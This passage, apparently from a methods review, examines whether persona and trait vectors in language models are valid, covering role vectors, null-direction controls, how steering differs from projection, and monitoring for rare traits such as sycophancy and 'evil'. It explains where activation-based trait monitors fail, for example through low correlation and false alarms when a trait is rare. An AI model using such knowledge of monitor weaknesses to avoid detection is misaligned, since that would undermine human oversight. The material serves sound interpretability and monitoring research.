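This removes what the question contributes regardless of the role. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it expressed the role, and the researchers kept only those that scored 2 or 3. They built one vector from the in-domain answers and another from the out-of-domain answers, giving higher-scoring answers more weight. They then averaged the two vectors with equal weight so that the more numerous out-of-domain questions would not dominate.

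If the vectors represented only subject matter, a role's in-domain and out-of-domain vectors should not resemble each other any more than vectors for different roles do. The table gives the average cosines for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a sampling temperature of 1.0, alongside the steering results:

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain and out-of-domain vectors, same role | 0.79 | 0.77 |
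| In-domain and out-of-domain vectors, different roles | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Best gain in role expression from steering | +22.8 points | +7.0 points |

Matching each in-domain vector with the nearest average out-of-domain vector, and each out-of-domain vector with the nearest in-domain average, almost always identified the right role. The exception was Llama's cashier, whose out-of-domain vectors matched correctly in as few as 10 per cent of extractions at one temperature. The vectors hardly changed when Sampedro Mazon and colleagues repeated the extraction 30 times. Even the law professor and the lawyer had clearly different vectors.

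This is good evidence that the vectors don't mainly encode topic. It is weaker evidence that they don't encode the wording of the role prompt, because the same prompt came before both the in-domain and the out-of-domain answers. A vector that encoded only that wording would also be stable across repeated extractions and consistent across domains.

The comparison with the default prompt also leaves in anything that all six role prompts have in common. Between 36 and 84 per cent of each role vector's squared length lay along a direction shared by all six, which helps explain why vectors for different roles were so similar. Subtracting the average role vector before computing cosines would give a fairer comparison. Zhou and colleagues found that the correlations between their old and new multipliers fell from 0.97–0.99 to 0.15–0.63 when the shared average was removed.

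For the steering test, a judge counted an answer as a success if it was coherent and fully in role. On Qwen at temperature 1.0, adding the role vector raised the success rate from 9.3 to 32.0 per cent. The gain was mostly specific to the intended role, since success on that role's rubric rose by 24.7 points more than the average change on the other five. Adding a random vector of the same size made no clear difference. But the role vector did no better than a role prompt, and on in-domain questions it did 24.4 points worse.

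On Llama, steering raised success by only 7.0 points at temperature 0, when the model always picks the most likely next token. At the other two temperatures, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. A further search over 103 combinations of layers and strengths found none that raised Llama's average role score, while 37 of 70 combinations raised Qwen's.

Llama's role vectors were stable and usually identified the right role, even though they steered the model weakly. Someone who judged them by steering alone would have rejected them. The difficulty is not specific to roles, because a vector intended to make the model write French also failed on Llama, although the same procedure worked on Qwen. The cause may be the extraction or steering method. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues point out that Chen's team had steered the same Llama model with directions built from opposed prompts.

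### Null directions for steering and for correlation

A real steering effect may have nothing to do with the trait, because any large change to the activations can disturb a model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues checked for this by steering with two null directions at the same layer and strength as the persona vectors. The first was a random direction, with each coordinate drawn from a normal distribution. For the second, they took the responses used to compute the persona vector, flipped each one's positive or negative label with probability one half, and recomputed the difference of means. This keeps the extraction data but removes its systematic link with the trait.

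They tested four traits at five stages of the model's training, with three random seeds for each kind of null direction. The real vectors changed trait scores three to ten times as much as the null directions. For sycophancy, the null directions usually lowered the scores slightly, while the real vector raised them by up to 42.5 points. The steering effect therefore depends on the direction of the disturbance, not just its size.

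A steering null cannot replace a null for correlations, because a direction that has no effect when added can still give projections that correlate with the scores. Suppose activations have 3,584 dimensions and half their variance lies along one axis, which follows reply length. A random unit vector typically has a cosine of only about 0.01 with that axis, but the axis has so much variance that projections onto the vector typically correlate with length at about 0.56 in absolute value. If length correlates with the trait scores at 0.8, and the rest of the activation is unrelated to them, the projections typically correlate with the scores at about 0.45 in absolute value. If the length axis has only a tenth of the variance, this falls to about 0.18.

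To estimate the correlations that arise without trait information, a researcher can project the test responses onto many random "null" directions and correlate each set of projections with the trait scores. By chance alone, the real direction's correlation would be larger in absolute value than those of all 19 null directions about one time in 20, if 19 were used. Three null directions are too few. The layer also needs to be chosen in the same way for the null directions as for the real one, or the real direction gets an unfair advantage.

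Label-shuffled directions are usually a tougher comparison for correlations. They are built from real activations, so they tend to point along the axes where responses vary most, such as length or topic. But they can also contain some of the trait direction, because random relabelling seldom divides the trait-showing responses perfectly evenly, so a high correlation from a shuffled direction may come partly from the trait. Splitting only the trait-lacking responses into two random groups avoids most of this problem.

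Outperforming random directions is weak evidence that a direction tracks the trait, since a direction that mixes sycophancy with warmth will outperform them too. A better comparison is a direction built by the same method from an irrelevant contrast, such as formal and casual instructions. Nghiem and colleagues used both random directions and style concepts when they tested their fine-tuning monitor.

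### Steering and natural variation

A steering test and a projection test measure different things. Suppose later layers produce trait expression equal to $g \cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation and $g$ is the direction they respond to. Adding $c\,v$ to the activation, where $v$ is the trait direction being tested, then changes the expression by $c\,(g \cdot v)$. But when the trait rises naturally by one unit and shifts the activation by $a$, the projection onto $v$ changes by $v \cdot a$.

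One of these two quantities can be large while the other is zero. In two dimensions, let $a = (1, 0)$, $g = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $v = (0, 1)$. Steering along $v$ raises the trait by 0.8 per unit, more than steering along the true trait direction $a$, which raises it by 0.6. But $v \cdot a = 0$, so the projection onto $v$ does not change when the trait varies naturally.

Gilg and colleagues' larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, showed the opposite mismatch, with good prediction but little steering. At one layer, the probe predicted preferences with a correlation of 0.946, slightly better than the 0.874 at the layer where they steered Gemma. But steering at that layer changed the probability that Qwen chose a given task by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 for Gemma, and much stronger steering never changed it by more than 0.17. The Qwen test used only ten pairs of tasks, but the difference is too large for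 that to matter much.

Even in Gemma, the effect of adding the direction does not show that the model's choices depend on it. When Gilg and colleagues removed the direction from the activations, the model made the same choice in 98 to 99 per cent of cases. Removing random directions changed more of its choices. They suggest that many other directions also contribute to the choice, or that removing one direction out of 5,376 is too small a change to be informative.

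Steering can also move a trait in the wrong direction. In *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated 710 real people to see whether conversations between these "twins" would predict how much the people liked each other. Some twins had a steering vector that combined a component for the individual with a learned contribution from the person's Big Five scores. Training aimed to make the model speak like the person.

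Ye and colleagues then changed one trait setting at a time from −1 to +1 and gave the steered model a personality questionnaire. The score for that trait fell by 0.08 on average (95 per cent interval 0.06 to 0.10), whereas the trait labels implied it would rise. This reversal was small, but it remained after they retrained the vectors.

The directions may still be related to the traits, because the vectors came from people's speech, while the questionnaire measures how a model describes itself, and the two may differ. But adding a person's own vector didn't improve predictions of that person's unseen speech, so there is little evidence that the vectors captured the person's style either. The result mainly shows that a steering test should measure what the claim is about. A questionnaire is a poor choice if the claim is about how sociable a chatbot sounds in conversation.

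Steering strength also matters. For most traits, Moskvoretskii and colleagues added a vector half as long as an average activation, which may push activations far outside the range of ordinary responses. A more relevant test would shift the projection by about one standard deviation, measured across ordinary responses. If natural variation along the direction reflects the trait, trait scores should rise about as much as the relation between projections and scores predicts. If they rise much less, a confound probably produces part of the correlation, although later layers might also respond differently to an artificial change.

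### Rare traits in uninstructed responses

The most demanding test uses responses from a model that has received no instruction about the trait, as in most monitoring. This is difficult because serious traits are usually rare in such responses. Buchan's model, for instance, was rarely sycophantic under a neutral prompt. In the pretraining study, unsteered continuations of neutral prompts had an average evil score of 1.6 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 7.6, so at most 2 or 3 per cent of them can have scored 50 or more. The study's standard evaluation uses 20 prompts with ten continuations each, and only a handful of those 200 responses would be clearly evil.

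A range this narrow can greatly lower the correlation. Suppose half the responses in an instructed batch score near 90 for evil and half near 10, for a standard deviation of about 40, and the projections correlate with the scores at 0.90. With the same slope and the same scatter around the regression line, the correlation would be only 0.37 in a batch with a standard deviation of 7.6. Random judge error with a standard deviation of 5 points would account for less than 2 per cent of the variance in the instructed scores but 43 per cent in the narrower batch.

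For a trait that is either present or absent, the correlation depends directly on how common it is. Let $p$ be the share of responses that show the trait, and let the average projection be $d$ standard deviations higher in those responses, with the same spread in both groups. Then

$$r = \frac{d\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{1 + d^2 p(1-p)}} .$$

The table shows how an excellent direction, with $d = 3$ and normally distributed projections, performs as the trait becomes rarer. The last column assumes an alarm that catches 90 per cent of responses with the trait.

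| Responses with the trait | Correlation | AUC | Flagged responses that show the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.98 | 95% |
| 2% | 0.39 | 0.98 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.98 | 2% |

The direction separates the two groups equally well in every row, so a correlation of 0.09 is no reason to discard it. But for the rarest trait, 98 per cent of the alarms would be false, which the AUC of 0.98 does not reflect. Mahadik and Skapars balanced their test sets between positive and negative examples, as in the first row. Their results can show whether a direction carries over to new data, but not how useful an alarm would be at natural rates.

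Sample size is also a problem when the trait is rare. If the trait appears in 0.1 per cent of responses, a thousand responses contain one positive example on average, and the correlation depends almost entirely on that example's projection. To find more examples without instructing the model to show the trait, a researcher can score all the responses with high projections and a random sample of the rest, then weight each response by the inverse of its chance of selection. Without the random sample, the researcher would miss every response that shows the trait but has a low projection.
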